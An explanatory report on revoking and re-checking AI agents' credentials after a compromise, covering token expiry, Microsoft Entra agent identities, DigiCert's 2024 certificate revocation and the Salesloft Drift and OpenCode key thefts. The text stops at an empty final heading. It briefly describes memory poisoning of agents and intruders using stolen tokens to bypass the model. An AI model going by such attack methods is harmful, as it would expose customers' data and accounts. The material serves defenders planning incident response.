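# Incident response for mass revocation and re-evaluation of AI agents after a compromise

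## What revocation cancels and what survives it

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, permissions and a task, which acts over many steps without a person approving each one. To reach e-mail, files or code, it needs credentials, such as passwords, keys, certificates or tokens, that prove identity to a system. Revocation means cancelling a credential or permission before it expires. In a mass revocation, an operator cancels many of them together for one shared reason. The operator then has to check the agents before readmission, when they get their access back.

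Suppose a software company sells an agent that sorts invoices. It has 300 customers, each with its own tenant (one customer's separate area within a shared service) and 20 agents. All 6,000 agents get their access through one secret that the company keeps, and an intruder copies it. Nobody can tell from a credential whether a request comes from an agent or from the intruder, so the company has to cancel access for all 6,000 agents, including the thousands that are probably fine. How much the company can cancel, and how fast, depends on what the agents have in common and how they sign in.

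### What the agents share

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers on agent security, lists five features of the systems it covers. A language model plans the steps while the agent runs. Tools let the agent change things outside itself, such as files or web services. Its memory lasts from one session to the next. It has privileged execution, meaning real powers on someone's machine or cloud account. Outsiders can write more tools for it. A responder's inventory of an agent should cover these five features, along with the agent's standing instructions and credentials.

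Agents share most of these parts. A vendor writes the instructions once and ships them to everyone. Thousands of agents may call the same model and tool server. Their credentials may all be based on one template, and they depend on a signing key, the secret a service uses to make tokens that other systems accept as genuine. Memory is the part most likely to differ between agents, so it is also slow to check.

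The best records of large revocations concern ordinary software. Agents are similar to ordinary software in how they sign in. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that Microsoft built its agent identities as variants of its existing application identities, which are accounts that software, rather than a person, uses to sign in to a tenant. The comparison is weaker for everything else. Unlike a typical payroll program, an agent may carry a memory that changes its later decisions, and its next step may depend on the wording of an e-mail it has just read.

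### How an agent gets in

Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, is a good worked example because its agent identities are documented in detail. Microsoft calls the template for these identities an "agent identity blueprint".

The template declares which permissions its agents need, and an administrator in the customer's tenant consents to them before the agents get access. Microsoft lets agents inherit permissions from the template, so one approval can apply to every agent in the organisation that uses it.

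The agent then needs a token, an often short-lived credential that lets its holder use a service within set permissions. According to Datadog Security Labs, the agent has no secret of its own, so the software presents the template's credential to Entra ID and receives an intermediate token for one named agent. The software then exchanges that for a second token, in the agent's own name, that works for one particular service. Entra ID signs this second token. When the agent presents it, the service checks the signature against Entra ID's public key, reads the permissions and expiry time, and allows the request.

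Compass Security (2026) lists three ways for such an agent to sign in: on its own account as software, on behalf of a user, or through a user account that belongs to the agent. Blocking one may not block the others. An agent may also hand part of its job to another agent, which may hold its own tokens that stay valid after the first agent's token is cancelled. Responders can revoke only the identities they have listed, and *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025), a talk from the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through security incidents, counts agent-to-agent trust among the identities that AI systems create and that never appear in responders' inventories.

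### How long access outlasts the order

Whether revocation takes effect immediately depends on how a service validates tokens. Some tokens are only reference numbers, so the service must check with the issuer to learn what they permit, and a revoked token fails at its next use. Other tokens contain their own permissions and expiry time, signed by the issuer. The service validates these without contacting the issuer, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires.

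Entra ID issues self-contained access tokens. Software gets new ones by using refresh tokens, which last longer. If an administrator disables a compromised account and cancels its refresh tokens, an access token the intruder already holds can still work for up to 90 minutes, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post from the security firm ERNW.

Access that still works after someone has ordered revocation is residual access, and it has a simple bound:

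**residual access ≤ propagation delay + remaining token life**

The delay is the time between the revocation order and the moment the issuer stops making new tokens. The remaining life is counted from that moment. In the worst case, an agent fetches a new token just before the issuer stops, so the token's full life remains. With 60-minute tokens and a 5-minute delay, access can last 65 minutes after the order. In that time, an agent that acts once every 10 seconds can take 390 more actions, and the 6,000 invoice agents together can take 2.34 million.

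| Arrangement, each with a 5-minute delay | Longest residual access | Further actions per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Service learns of the revocation and checks at every use | 5 minutes | 30 |
| 10-minute tokens, accepted until expiry | 15 minutes | 90 |
| 60-minute tokens, accepted until expiry | 65 minutes | 390 |
| 90-minute tokens, accepted until expiry | 95 minutes | 570 |
| 28-hour tokens, and no revocation signal arrives | 28 hours 5 minutes | 10,110 |

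The token lifetimes in the table are real settings. By default, Microsoft gives each access token a random lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes, and administrators can set it as low as 10 minutes. The 28-hour tokens are used in sessions where the service is supposed to receive revocation notices directly.

Tokens sometimes stop working before they expire. Insinuator reports earlier tests by Fabian Bader in which Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft 365 data, in some cases rejected even ordinary tokens early after he disabled or deleted the account.

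The cases where the bound does not apply are more worrying. Microsoft's refresh tokens have no maximum age and last until someone revokes them or they go unused for 90 days. If responders forget to revoke one, the agent can use it to get another access token. A credential planted by the intruder has the same effect, because it still works after responders cancel the one first stolen. If the intruder has the signing key, the issuer can't stop them by refusing to issue tokens, because they can make their own with any expiry time.

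### Cancelling many identities at once

The most direct method is for an administrator to disable the agents' parent template. Microsoft then stops all the template's agents from authenticating, so the invoice company could halt new sign-ins for all 6,000 with one action. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a newer step named "Disable in all tenants" and a warning that agents in other tenants may fail. A customer who does not want to wait for the vendor can remove the template's "principal", which represents it in the customer's own tenant.

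Only the template can hold credentials for its agents. Datadog Security Labs points out that anyone who adds a credential there can therefore act as any agent made from it, in any tenant. It puts the maximum at 250 agents per template in each tenant, but Microsoft applies that cap only to outside platforms that create agents under the application's own permissions, so the number can be higher elsewhere. The same restriction also helps responders, because they can start their search for planted credentials at the template. With ordinary applications, an intruder may also be able to hide a credential on the local account in each tenant.

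Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes the blocking of new tokens but does not cover tokens that agents already hold. A plan should therefore assume that existing tokens keep working until they expire, unless someone has disabled a test agent and measured a shorter time.

Disabling the template is usually better than deleting it, because disabling keeps every object in place for the investigation. After a deletion, Microsoft cleans up the child agents in the background, with a delay that can last hours or days, and an administrator then has to restore each agent individually. A customer cannot leave a template running and only block it from creating more agents, because Microsoft grants that permission automatically and does not let anyone revoke it. The customer has to disable or remove the principal instead.

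The template switch also has no effect on agents that never had a template. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, two Microsoft products for building agents, may have registered agents as ordinary applications. EntraDiff reproduces a Microsoft notice that automatic migration of the Copilot Studio agents began in September 2026, so for some time many tenants will have agents with and without templates.

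A hold across a whole tenant requires three Microsoft access policies: one for agents signing in as themselves, one for agents' user accounts, and one for people signing in to agents. EntraDiff notes Microsoft's clarification that policies aimed at agent identities do not affect an agent acting on behalf of a user, because the token belongs to the user. Microsoft advises administrators to run the policies first in report-only mode, which shows their effect without blocking anything. A live compromise leaves little time for this trial, so it needs to happen months earlier. The hold may also be slow to take effect, since Microsoft warns that services such as Exchange and SharePoint can take up to a day to apply changes to access policies in general.

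Replacing the signing key invalidates every token signed with the old key, forged or genuine, whatever its expiry time, once every service has discarded its stored copy of the old public key. The slowest service therefore determines the delay. This is the only one of these methods that deals with a stolen signing key. It is also the least selective, because it cuts off every tenant that depends on the key, including those the intruder never touched.

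Broadcasting the revocation is the more selective route, but the standards for it are uneven. OAuth 2.0, the common standard for delegated access, defines a revocation request, but it informs only the issuer, so services that accept self-contained tokens are not notified. OAuth also lets services check a token with the issuer at each use. Insinuator found that Entra ID supports neither, and Microsoft's stated reason for leaving out the second is that an extra round trip for every call adds too much overhead. An internet draft proposed publishing a list of revoked tokens for services to check, but it expired without adoption.

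The OpenID Shared Signals Framework instead has the issuer and the service send each other events as they happen. Under its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, an issuer can signal a service to stop accepting tokens for an account that an administrator has just disabled. Microsoft's version aims for near real time but allows for a delay of up to 15 minutes. At that maximum delay, the agent in the worked example would take 90 actions instead of 390.

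That holds only where a service takes part, and few do. Insinuator requested tokens for hundreds of Microsoft's own services and could inspect 740 of them. Only 33, about 4.5 per cent, were marked as supporting it. Neither Azure Key Vault, where organisations store their secrets, nor Azure Storage showed any sign of support. Even when a service supports it, the client software has to request a revocable token, and some of Microsoft's own programs regularly did not. A thief with an unbound refresh token can request an ordinary token instead.

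Insinuator also timed the signals, running each event three times with user accounts. SharePoint and Teams mostly cut access within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to 5 minutes, and Microsoft Graph ranged from seconds to several minutes for the same event. Three runs are too few to treat these times as guaranteed, but the times vary enough that a plan should record a separate delay for each service.

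None of those timings concerned agents. Coverage is even narrower for software identities. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, early revocation applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, requires the developer to opt in, and excludes managed identities, whose credentials Azure manages. The document does not mention agent identities. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that an administrator can trigger early revocation directly by marking an application identity as compromised, provided that its tokens are revocable.

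Short token lifetimes limit exposure without anyone's cooperation. Ten-minute tokens reduce the worked example to 90 actions even if no revocation signal arrives, but they need constant renewal. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes as a general remedy and abandoned them because they made services less reliable without removing the risk. It then allowed lifetimes of up to 28 hours where revocation signals operate, which is reasonable only if the signals arrive. Seven of the 33 supporting services in Insinuator's sample issued these long-lived tokens, which a missed revocation event can leave usable for about a day.

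According to GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026), administrators can revoke all credentials of a single type, such as personal access tokens, without affecting the rest. Google's *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) proposes a fresh access decision for every action on every resource, with "containments" that remove some or all of an agent's access as risk rises. In such a system, a token's remaining lifetime would hardly matter. The paper sets out a vision, however, and reports no measurements of how quickly a containment takes effect.

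### Revoking, stopping, withdrawing and undoing

People say they have "shut down" an agent after doing any of four things, and a plan that uses one word for all four will go wrong.

Revoking the agent removes its access to other systems, but the program may still be running. If it has privileged execution on a laptop or server, it can read the local disk or finish a script it has already started without a token.

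Stopping the running work means ending the agent's program, along with any queued tasks and helper agents. The credentials remain valid, so a thief who holds a copy can still use them. Saul warns that killing an agent can also corrupt the state of downstream systems. For example, if an agent is halted after debiting one account but before crediting another, the books will be wrong. He wants a decision tree for each component, drawn up in advance, that gives the business cost of each option and names who may accept that cost.

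Whoever serves a model decides whether to withdraw it, and withdrawal affects every agent that runs on it, including those in tenants with no other connection to the incident. The agents keep their identities and permissions. If the operator has set up a fallback, another model may pick up the same task a moment later with the same access. This may be desirable when the fault lies in the model, but withdrawing the model does nothing about a stolen key.

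Undoing what the agent did is separate from all three and takes the longest. Some actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer's bank, can't be reversed the way files can be restored from backups. To know what needs undoing, investigators need records of the agent's prompts, outputs and decisions, which, as Saul points out, exist only if someone collected them before the incident. Changes to the agent's memory also need undoing. Chen and colleagues describe memory poisoning, in which corrupted stored material shapes later behaviour, so an agent that returns with new credentials and its old memory may resume the compromised behaviour. Their review finds the research weak on both memory integrity and capability revocation, and only two of the 50 papers it covers deal mainly with operations.

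### The stages of a response

The usual framework for this work comes from NIST, the American standards institute. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025) is the third revision of the institute's guide, Special Publication 800-61. It ties incident response to all six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework (NIST, 2025). According to CISO Insights' *Integrating Incident Response*, Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, with lessons feeding back throughout.

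For a fleet of agents, preparation includes inventorying identities, choosing token lifetimes and rehearsing the policies that disable agents. Detection establishes which shared component has failed. Response includes revoking credentials and stopping running work, and the order of these steps needs its own discussion. Recovery includes undoing the effects of the compromise and readmitting agents. With 300 tenants, response and recovery will overlap, since one customer may be readmitting its agents while another is still finding out how many it has.

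## Web certificates and the required mass revocation plan

A certificate authority checks that a customer controls a web address and then signs a certificate, which browsers accept as proof that they have reached the genuine site. Because the authority runs the same check for many customers, one error in that check can put thousands of certificates in breach of the industry's rules. The authority then has to revoke them all within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault.

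The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, writes these rules, called the Baseline Requirements. Each browser maker enforces them by deciding which issuers its browser trusts. The industry is a useful example because it has a public record of mass revocations and, since 2025, a formal duty to plan for them.

### A missing underscore

DigiCert, a large American certificate authority, lets customers prove that they control a domain by publishing a random value in its records in DNS, the public directory that connects web names to servers. In one version of this method, the random value becomes the name of a new subdomain, and the rules require an underscore in front of it.

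Rowley's *DigiCert*, the company's main incident report, traces the error to 2019, when engineers began splitting one large validation program into separate services. The old program added the underscore automatically, but one path through the new services neither added it nor checked for it.

Nobody noticed the fault for almost five years. In June 2024 engineers merged the code that generates the random values and fixed the fault without knowing it. The next month an outside researcher asked DigiCert whether certificates validated without an underscore needed to be revoked. Support staff kept asking for the serial number of a faulty certificate, and spot checks found nothing, mainly because they sampled certificates issued after the accidental fix. On 27 July engineers reviewed the older code and found the cause within a day. Someone investigating an agent could make the same mistake by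 testing the current version instead of the one that was running at the time.

DigiCert counted 83,267 affected certificates belonging to 6,807 customers. That count probably includes some certificates that were validated correctly. The system had not recorded which customers had added the underscore themselves, so DigiCert had to treat every certificate validated this way as faulty.

DigiCert (2024) asked customers to treat the revocation as an emergency while telling them that the risk was practically negligible. Its notice described the danger as a chance match between a random value and a real subdomain. A commenter on the incident report disagreed. Some services let the public create subdomains but reserve names that start with an underscore. Without the underscore, an attacker could request a certificate for the whole service, register the random value as an ordinary subdomain and receive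 a genuine certificate for a domain they did not own. The commenter's account better explains the 24-hour rule.

### How 24 hours became five days

DigiCert could have revoked all the certificates in about an hour and a half. It spent nearly all of its response time finding them, telling customers and deciding whether to delay revocation.

| Event in 2024 (UTC) | Hours since engineers found the cause | Hours since DigiCert had its list |
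|---|---|---|
| Engineers report the cause, 28 July, 03:56 | 0 | |
| DigiCert files a preliminary public report, 29 July, 02:17 | 22 | |
| DigiCert has the full list and notifies customers, 29 July, 22:36 | 43 | 0 |
| A court forbids revocation for one customer, 30 July, 19:01 | 63 | 20 |
| DigiCert decides to delay, 30 July, 19:52 | 64 | 21 |
| DigiCert finishes revoking web certificates, 3 August, 19:30 | 160 | 117 |

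DigiCert counted its 24 hours from when it had the list of affected certificates. It had already written in a preliminary report, filed 20 hours earlier, that the 24-hour rule applied. If the 24 hours had started with that report, the deadline would have passed less than four hours after customers received their notice. A plan needs to specify which event starts the deadline period, or the operator will choose one under pressure.

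The list took so long partly because only one team could extract the data, and that team was not readily available when the problem was discovered. In the discussion under the separate report on the delay (Rowley, 2024, in *DigiCert*), which ran well into 2025, the company said it was training other teams and aimed to produce such a list within six hours at any time of day.

DigiCert notified customers by e-mail and phone, on its status page, and through a banner in their accounts. Some customers mistook the e-mail for phishing. Others said it never arrived, and some first heard the news on Reddit. The banner reached only customers who logged in during the five days, and not all customers did.

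Each customer had about 12 affected certificates on average. If replacing one took half an hour (an illustrative figure), that meant six hours of work, which could be done within a day only if someone read the notice promptly and had the authority to change the servers. Large customers had far more to do. DigiCert reported that operators of critical infrastructure, including telecommunications networks, cloud services and healthcare organisations, could not replace all their certificates in time without interrupting their services.

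One customer, Alegeus Technologies, obtained a temporary restraining order from a federal court in Utah. The order barred DigiCert, for seven days or until a hearing, from revoking the certificates for 72 Alegeus websites. DigiCert's terms allowed it to revoke without notice, but a US court can grant such an order before hearing the other side, and DigiCert's lawyers wrote that no contract wording can stop a customer from asking for one. DigiCert helped Alegeus renew its certificates, and on 2 August the two companies jointly asked the court to lift the order, which it did the next day.

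The order covered less than 0.1 per cent of the certificates. DigiCert itself chose to delay revoking the other 83,195. At first it refused every request for more time. Between 02:10 and 12:56 UTC on 30 July, before the court had ruled, it consulted the browser makers about the likely disruption. Google's Chrome team replied that it had no power to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the harm on each side. It added that this delay alone would not be grounds for enforcement. After these talks, DigiCert decided that some customers had exceptional circumstances.

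DigiCert received about 500 requests for a delay once customers heard that one was possible. It had kept no record of who had a good reason, because it had planned to refuse everyone. Reviewing the requests also took time away from helping customers replace their certificates. On 1 August it stopped sorting the requests and postponed every revocation until 3 August, except for customers who reported that they had finished replacing their certificates.

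DigiCert tried to write its criteria for exceptions during the incident, and never worked out which cases had been exceptional. It concluded that a certificate authority that hints that delay is possible will be flooded with requests, and it has since removed "exceptional circumstances" from its procedures. One commenter thought DigiCert should have revoked everything first and told customers afterwards, which would have met the deadline but caused outages at hospitals and phone companies. An operator can defend either a strict rule or a short list of exceptions with named evidence for each, but it has to choose between them before an incident.

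### What the industry then required

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, required certificate authorities to have a mass revocation plan by 1 September 2025. Ben Wilson of Mozilla then proposed a similar duty for the whole industry. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) passed on 22 July 2025. Of the 30 issuers that voted, 29, including DigiCert, supported it, and Entrust abstained. Cisco, Microsoft and Mozilla, the only makers of browsers and other software to vote, all supported it.

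The ballot added section 5.7.1.2, *Mass Revocation Plans*, to the Baseline Requirements. Each authority's plan must set measurable thresholds for activation and say who starts, coordinates and carries out the response. It must explain how the authority will notify customers and keep their contact details up to date. It must also identify which steps are automated or could be, and set target times for triage, the start of revocation, replacement and the review afterwards. The authority must train staff, test the plan every year, and improve it using lessons from tests and real incidents.

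Such a plan would have helped DigiCert with its slow list and missed notices. However, none of the required elements covers exception requests or court orders, which dominated the last hours before DigiCert's deadline. Mozilla's separate guidance partly fills this gap by having certificate authorities contractually require customers to cooperate with revocation deadlines.

Since 1 December 2025, each certificate authority has had to state publicly, in its practices document, that it has a mass revocation plan, tests it annually and learns from the results. It must show the plan to its auditors on request but need not publish it. According to Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events*, auditors should also have access to the testing records, but the public audit statement need not mention the plan separately if the auditor covered section 5.7.1.2 and reported any findings. An outsider can therefore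 learn that a plan exists and whether an auditor objected to it, but not how long the last test took or what went wrong. If AI vendors adopted the same arrangement, customers who wanted those details would have to ask for them in the contract.

Mozilla also offers an optional template. It defines a mass revocation event as the revocation of a substantial number of web certificates within a relatively short time, because of a common cause, a compliance requirement or a security incident. The suggested tests are:

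- at least 100 affected certificates
- at least 1 per cent of the authority's active certificates
- a revocation deadline under the Baseline Requirements
- a need for major customer outreach, urgent operational changes or compliance reporting

The plan also takes effect if someone compromises the authority's private key, if a major vulnerability exposes the keys on customers' servers, or if a compliance failure affects more certificates than a threshold the authority sets.

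The first version of the template in Wilson's (2025) *Mass Revocation Incident Preparation and Testing Plan* joined the four tests with "or", so meeting any one was enough. The current version lists them without a conjunction, so an authority that copies it should specify whether one is still enough. This can matter because DigiCert estimated that about 0.4 per cent of the applicable domain validations were affected, and a percentage test alone might have missed an event that overwhelmed its staff. Agent operators will need their own thresholds, because one agent with broad permissions can do more harm than 100 idle certificates.

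The template has the authority contact customers, then replace certificates, then revoke the old ones. Wilson warned that replacement is often the most troublesome part and told authorities to plan for bottlenecks there. Replacing certificates before revoking them suits a compliance fault with no known attacker, but an intruder who already holds the credentials would keep access during the replacement.

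### The dispute over live tests

Mozilla had first wanted a tougher test. In *MRSP 3.0*, a public discussion of Mozilla's policy for certificate authorities, Wilson (2024) proposed that once a year each authority revoke 30 certificates within five days. They would be chosen at random from certificates that were in use on real websites and had nothing wrong with them.

Mike Shaver supported the idea, arguing that small, controlled revocations would expose weak points before an emergency did. He wanted someone outside the authority to run the draw, because an authority might be tempted to draw again if a major customer was picked. Matt Palmer, who had reported many revocation failures to authorities, added that procedures get worse when nobody uses them and that a test that doesn't use live certificates leaves out part of the process.

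Several certificate authorities objected. Roman Fischer of SwissSign said customers might sue for damages because his company's contracts did not cover preventive revocation. That problem looks solvable. Palmer and Jeremy Rowley both answered that such a revocation would count as a compliance matter. Rowley, who had announced his resignation from DigiCert in the incident report, also noted that an authority could add it to its published practices.

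Rowley still opposed the tests. He thought random outages would only make people resent browsers and authorities, and that shorter certificate lifetimes or compulsory automation would achieve more. Rich Salz, speaking from the point of view of Akamai, a large customer, said he was not paying an authority to take his services down. He asked whether customers could have replacements ready before the revocation, and Wilson was open to that. In the discussion under Rowley's report on the delay, Google's Chrome team recalled that it had also objected, at a CA/Browser Forum meeting, to revocation "fire drills".

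Martijn Katerbarg of Sectigo, another authority, made the most damaging objection. He wrote that Sectigo would handle 30 certificates by having a few employees contact the customers personally, which is impossible with 30,000, so the test would bypass the procedures it was supposed to check. He also estimated that if 55 authorities each revoked 30 certificates, out of roughly a billion, any one certificate would have a 0.000165 per cent chance of being selected in a year. Few customers would change their habits because of such a small risk. However, both points are stronger objections to the number 30 than to live testing, and Shaver suggested sampling in proportion to each authority's size.

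Katerbarg's colleague Rob Stradling, writing in a personal capacity, thought it unfair to burden authorities that met their deadlines. He counted 30 reports of delayed revocation in 2024, involving 20 authorities, so the problem went well beyond DigiCert. Palmer proposed a version aimed at the authorities that had missed their deadlines. In the year after closing a delay report, Mozilla would choose as many certificates as the authority had failed to revoke on time and require it to revoke them within the original deadline. DigiCert would have had to revoke about 83,000 more certificates.

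Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA, a Greek certificate authority, preferred having customers install new certificates within five days without revoking the old ones. Palmer replied that nobody could objectively confirm that customers had switched. Zacharopoulos conceded that an authority could check only publicly accessible sites. Shaver doubted that it could check even those, because one certificate may be installed on many servers behind a single address.

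On 3 February 2025 Wilson replaced the random revocations with tabletop exercises (in which staff talk through a scenario), simulations, parallel testing or test environments. None of these may involve revoking active certificates, and section 5.7.1.2 has the same restriction.

The compromise protects customers from needless outages, but it leaves their response, the weakest part of the process, untested. A simulation can measure how quickly staff produce a list of affected certificates, and DigiCert has planned exercises of that kind. DigiCert might well have passed such a test in July 2024, since its revocation system was ready, but the test couldn't have shown whether 6,807 customers would read an e-mail and act on it.

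### What automatic replacement changes

DigiCert's instructions for replacing a certificate by hand required customers to log in, find the certificate, generate a new request, ask for a reissue, complete any further validation and install the new certificate. The ACME protocol lets a customer's server request and renew certificates automatically. An extension, ACME Renewal Information (ARI), lets the server check with the certificate authority when to renew. Before a mass revocation, the authority can change the renewal time to "now". Servers that check in time replace their certificates before the revocation, so the revoked ones are no longer in use.

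Automatic renewal on a signal from the certificate authority removes most of the disruption of revocation and much of the argument for delay. DigiCert waited because its customers would have lost service, and it named their lack of automation as the main cause. But DigiCert did not support ARI at the time, so it could not send that signal even to customers who had automated their renewals, and some of them also missed the 24-hour deadline.

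DigiCert has since added ARI, but only for certificates that customers obtain through ACME. Sectigo's ARI service covers all its certificates, so monitoring software can warn customers who still install theirs by hand.

Even full use of ACME would leave some manual work. Shaver pointed out that many older systems will never support it, so someone still has to copy the new certificate onto an old load balancer or a partner's machine. DigiCert found that some customers require a person to approve an automated installation before it begins. Customers can discover these steps only by rehearsing a replacement from start to finish.

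An authority can also reduce the number of certificates it has to revoke. The 24-hour rule exempts short-lived certificates because they soon expire anyway, much as short token lifetimes limited the damage in the invoice example. Ryan Dickson of the Chrome team suggested checking each domain by several methods when issuing a certificate. If one method later proved faulty, the others would still show that the customer controlled the domain, and the certificate might not need revoking. DigiCert liked the idea but did not commit to it as a remedy for this incident.

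### Where certificates differ from agents

An agent vendor could run into most of DigiCert's difficulties, including the slow list and the customers who never saw the notice, but replacing an agent's credential differs from reissuing a certificate. A reissued certificate is sound once the authority has properly checked who controls the domain, and nobody has to monitor its behavior. An agent with a new credential still has its old memory, instructions and tools, so its operator has to test it before readmission. Automatic renewal makes certificates easier to revoke, but it would be dangerous for agents if it gave compromised ones new access without that test.

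Certificates also differ from agents in that they take no actions on their own. The faulty certificates stayed valid for up to 117 hours after DigiCert had its list, but they could do harm only if an attacker had obtained one by fraud and used it to impersonate a site. In the same 117 hours, an invoice agent that acts once every 10 seconds would take about 42,000 actions, and its operator would then have to find and undo the harmful ones.

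## Stolen customer keys at Salesloft Drift and OpenCode Console

DigiCert could cancel every faulty certificate itself because it had issued them all. Many AI products can't do that with the credentials they hold. A customer gives the product a token for its sales records, or a key to its account with a model provider, and another company issued that credential. If an intruder copies it, three parties may be able to act:

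- The platform, meaning the product that stored the credential, can delete its copy and warn customers.
- The issuer, the service that created the credential and accepts it, can start refusing it.
- The customer can cancel it through its own account with the issuer.

Salesloft Drift and OpenCode Console, breached in August 2025 and October 2026 respectively, asked their customers to cancel the keys themselves. Some issuers also intervened, with wider effects than customers could have achieved one by one.

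### A chatbot with access to many services

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to turn conversations with visitors into sales leads in Salesforce, a service where companies keep customer records (Krebs on Security, 2025). To create these leads, Drift holds a token for the customer's Salesforce tenant. Drift's owner, Salesloft, advertises more than 5,000 customers. It also let them connect its software to hundreds of other services, including Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

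Intruders stole the tokens and used them to download large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce tenants. They did not need the chatbot, because the tokens were genuine and Salesforce accepted their requests. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracked the intruders, said the theft involved no vulnerability in Salesforce. Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack argues that such attacks often go undetected because the attacker stays within the access a user already has.

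Switching off Drift would have left the copied tokens working, as stopping any agent would, so the breach is a fair guide to cancelling an agent's access. Because the intruders bypassed the AI model altogether, the breach doesn't show how to check an agent's memory or behaviour.

### What the narrow first notice cost

Customers learned the extent of the theft in stages.

| August 2025 | Event | What customers now had reason to cancel |
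|---|---|---|
| 8 | The data theft begins, by Google's dating | Nothing yet |
| 18 | Google's latest confirmed date for the theft | Nothing yet |
| 20 | Salesloft announces a security issue and asks customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce | Drift's token for Salesforce |
| 26 | Google warns that intruders used stolen tokens to take Salesforce data | Any passwords or keys in that data |
| 28 | Google extends its warning to every service connected to Drift; Salesforce blocks Drift | Every token that Drift held |

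Salesloft's 20 August instruction to reconnect Drift to Salesforce was correct for that one service, because reconnecting invalidates the existing token. But Salesloft did not tell customers that the tokens had been stolen, or mention the other services.

A customer that had connected Drift to Salesforce, Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon S3 and OpenAI, and followed the notice exactly, would have replaced only one of its five tokens. The other four could have stayed usable for eight more days, until Google told customers to invalidate everything. By then, Google had found that the intruders had used stolen tokens to read e-mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The intruders may have done this before 20 August, so the narrow notice may not have caused that loss.

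Leaving out the theft probably did more harm, because customers told only about a security issue would reconnect the software and not ask what had been stolen. According to Google, the intruders were searching the stolen records for AWS keys, VPN credentials and credentials for Snowflake, a cloud storage provider. Reconnecting Drift doesn't cancel any of these, so customers who relied on Salesloft's notice lost the six days between 20 and 26 August, when they could have been replacing them.

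Salesloft may not have known the full scope of the breach on the first day, and few companies would, but it could find out which tokens it stored. If it could not tell which of them an intruder had reached, the safer instruction was to cancel them all. At worst, this would have wasted some work reconnecting services the intruder had never touched.

Asking customers to reconnect so early was also a problem, because it gave a new token to the same platform that had just lost the old one. Salesloft announced only on 27 August that it had hired Mandiant, Google's incident response company, to look for the root cause. On 1 September Krebs on Security reported that it was still unclear how the intruders had obtained the tokens, and Mandiant's Charles Carmakal said it would be up to Salesloft to publish the findings. There is no evidence that the intruders stole the replacement tokens, but a customer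 who reconnected on 20 August could not rule this out. A plan should tell customers to disconnect first, and to reconnect only when investigators have found the way in and closed it.

On 28 August, Salesforce blocked Drift from connecting to Salesforce and two other Salesforce products, Slack and Pardot. The block applied to every customer at once, including any who had never read a notice. It also cut off customers who had followed Salesloft's instructions and reconnected. The block came eight days after Salesloft's notice and 20 days after the theft began. It could not protect a customer's Google Workspace or Azure account, because Salesforce does not issue the tokens for those accounts.

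### Keys that OpenCode could not cancel

OpenCode is an open-source AI agent for software developers. In July 2026 its founder claimed about 13 million monthly users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. People can run OpenCode on their own computers, where it stores their credentials. The breach affected only OpenCode Console, a hosted service that teams can pay for.

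A Console customer can save an API key from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The key lets software use the provider's models, and the provider bills the key's owner. When someone on the team sends a request, Console attaches the key and forwards the request to the provider, so nobody on the team has to see the key. This is safer in daily use, but one key may serve a whole team and all its agents, and some team members may not know which key they depend on.

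On the night of 16 October 2026 an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was retiring and gained access to keys belonging to 1.4 per cent of Console users. OpenCode e-mailed those users the next morning, telling them to revoke the keys with each provider and replace them. It has not said how many people or keys that is. If the old system no longer needed the keys, OpenCode could have deleted them as soon as it decided to retire the system. An operator's plan should call for deleting stored credentials from any system as soon as the operator decides to retire it, even if the system will run for some months more.

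As The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) explains, deleting a key from Console does not revoke it, so the provider still accepts it from anyone who has a copy. A spending limit set in Console does not help either, because Console counts only the requests that pass through it, and a thief sends requests straight to the provider. Customers therefore had to revoke the key or limit its use in the provider's own dashboard.

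Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) reports that several developers learned something was wrong from spending alerts and bills before they heard from OpenCode. Colin Parsons reported unauthorized charges of $281 from OpenAI and $168 from Anthropic. Preston Zeller put his losses at $1,700, and another user reported more than $700 of OpenAI usage before he disconnected his key. These figures come from the users themselves. OpenCode has acknowledged only that intruders may have reached the keys, and has not confirmed that anyone copied or used them. Theft is the likely explanation, because the reports came so close together.

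The providers acted without waiting for every customer to do so. Infobae reports that Anthropic revoked the keys it considered compromised, and that Google suspended projects where it detected misuse. OpenAI said it had worked with OpenCode to restore users' access and refund the credits spent during the attack. Google's approach would have missed any key that a thief had copied but not yet used. Safeguard, a security firm whose advice Infosecurity Magazine reproduces, accordingly told customers to revoke every exposed key, including those with no suspicious activity.

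OpenCode described the breach as related to a "large-scale distillation attack", which means collecting huge numbers of a model's answers to train a rival model without permission. This is possible, because Anthropic said in September 2026 that the groups behind such campaigns use stolen API keys, among other methods, to reach its models. But criminals also resell stolen keys to people who want free usage, and OpenCode has neither named a culprit nor explained the connection. Some security specialists have said publicly that it could be an ordinary breach whose final purpose nobody has proved.

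A customer's first step is to cancel the key, regardless of the dispute. The dispute could affect how long the customer keeps checking for misuse, because someone collecting answers for training might spread requests thinly over many keys so that no single bill stands out. OpenCode has not said when the intruder first got in, so customers should also check usage from well before 16 October.

### Dividing the work of revocation

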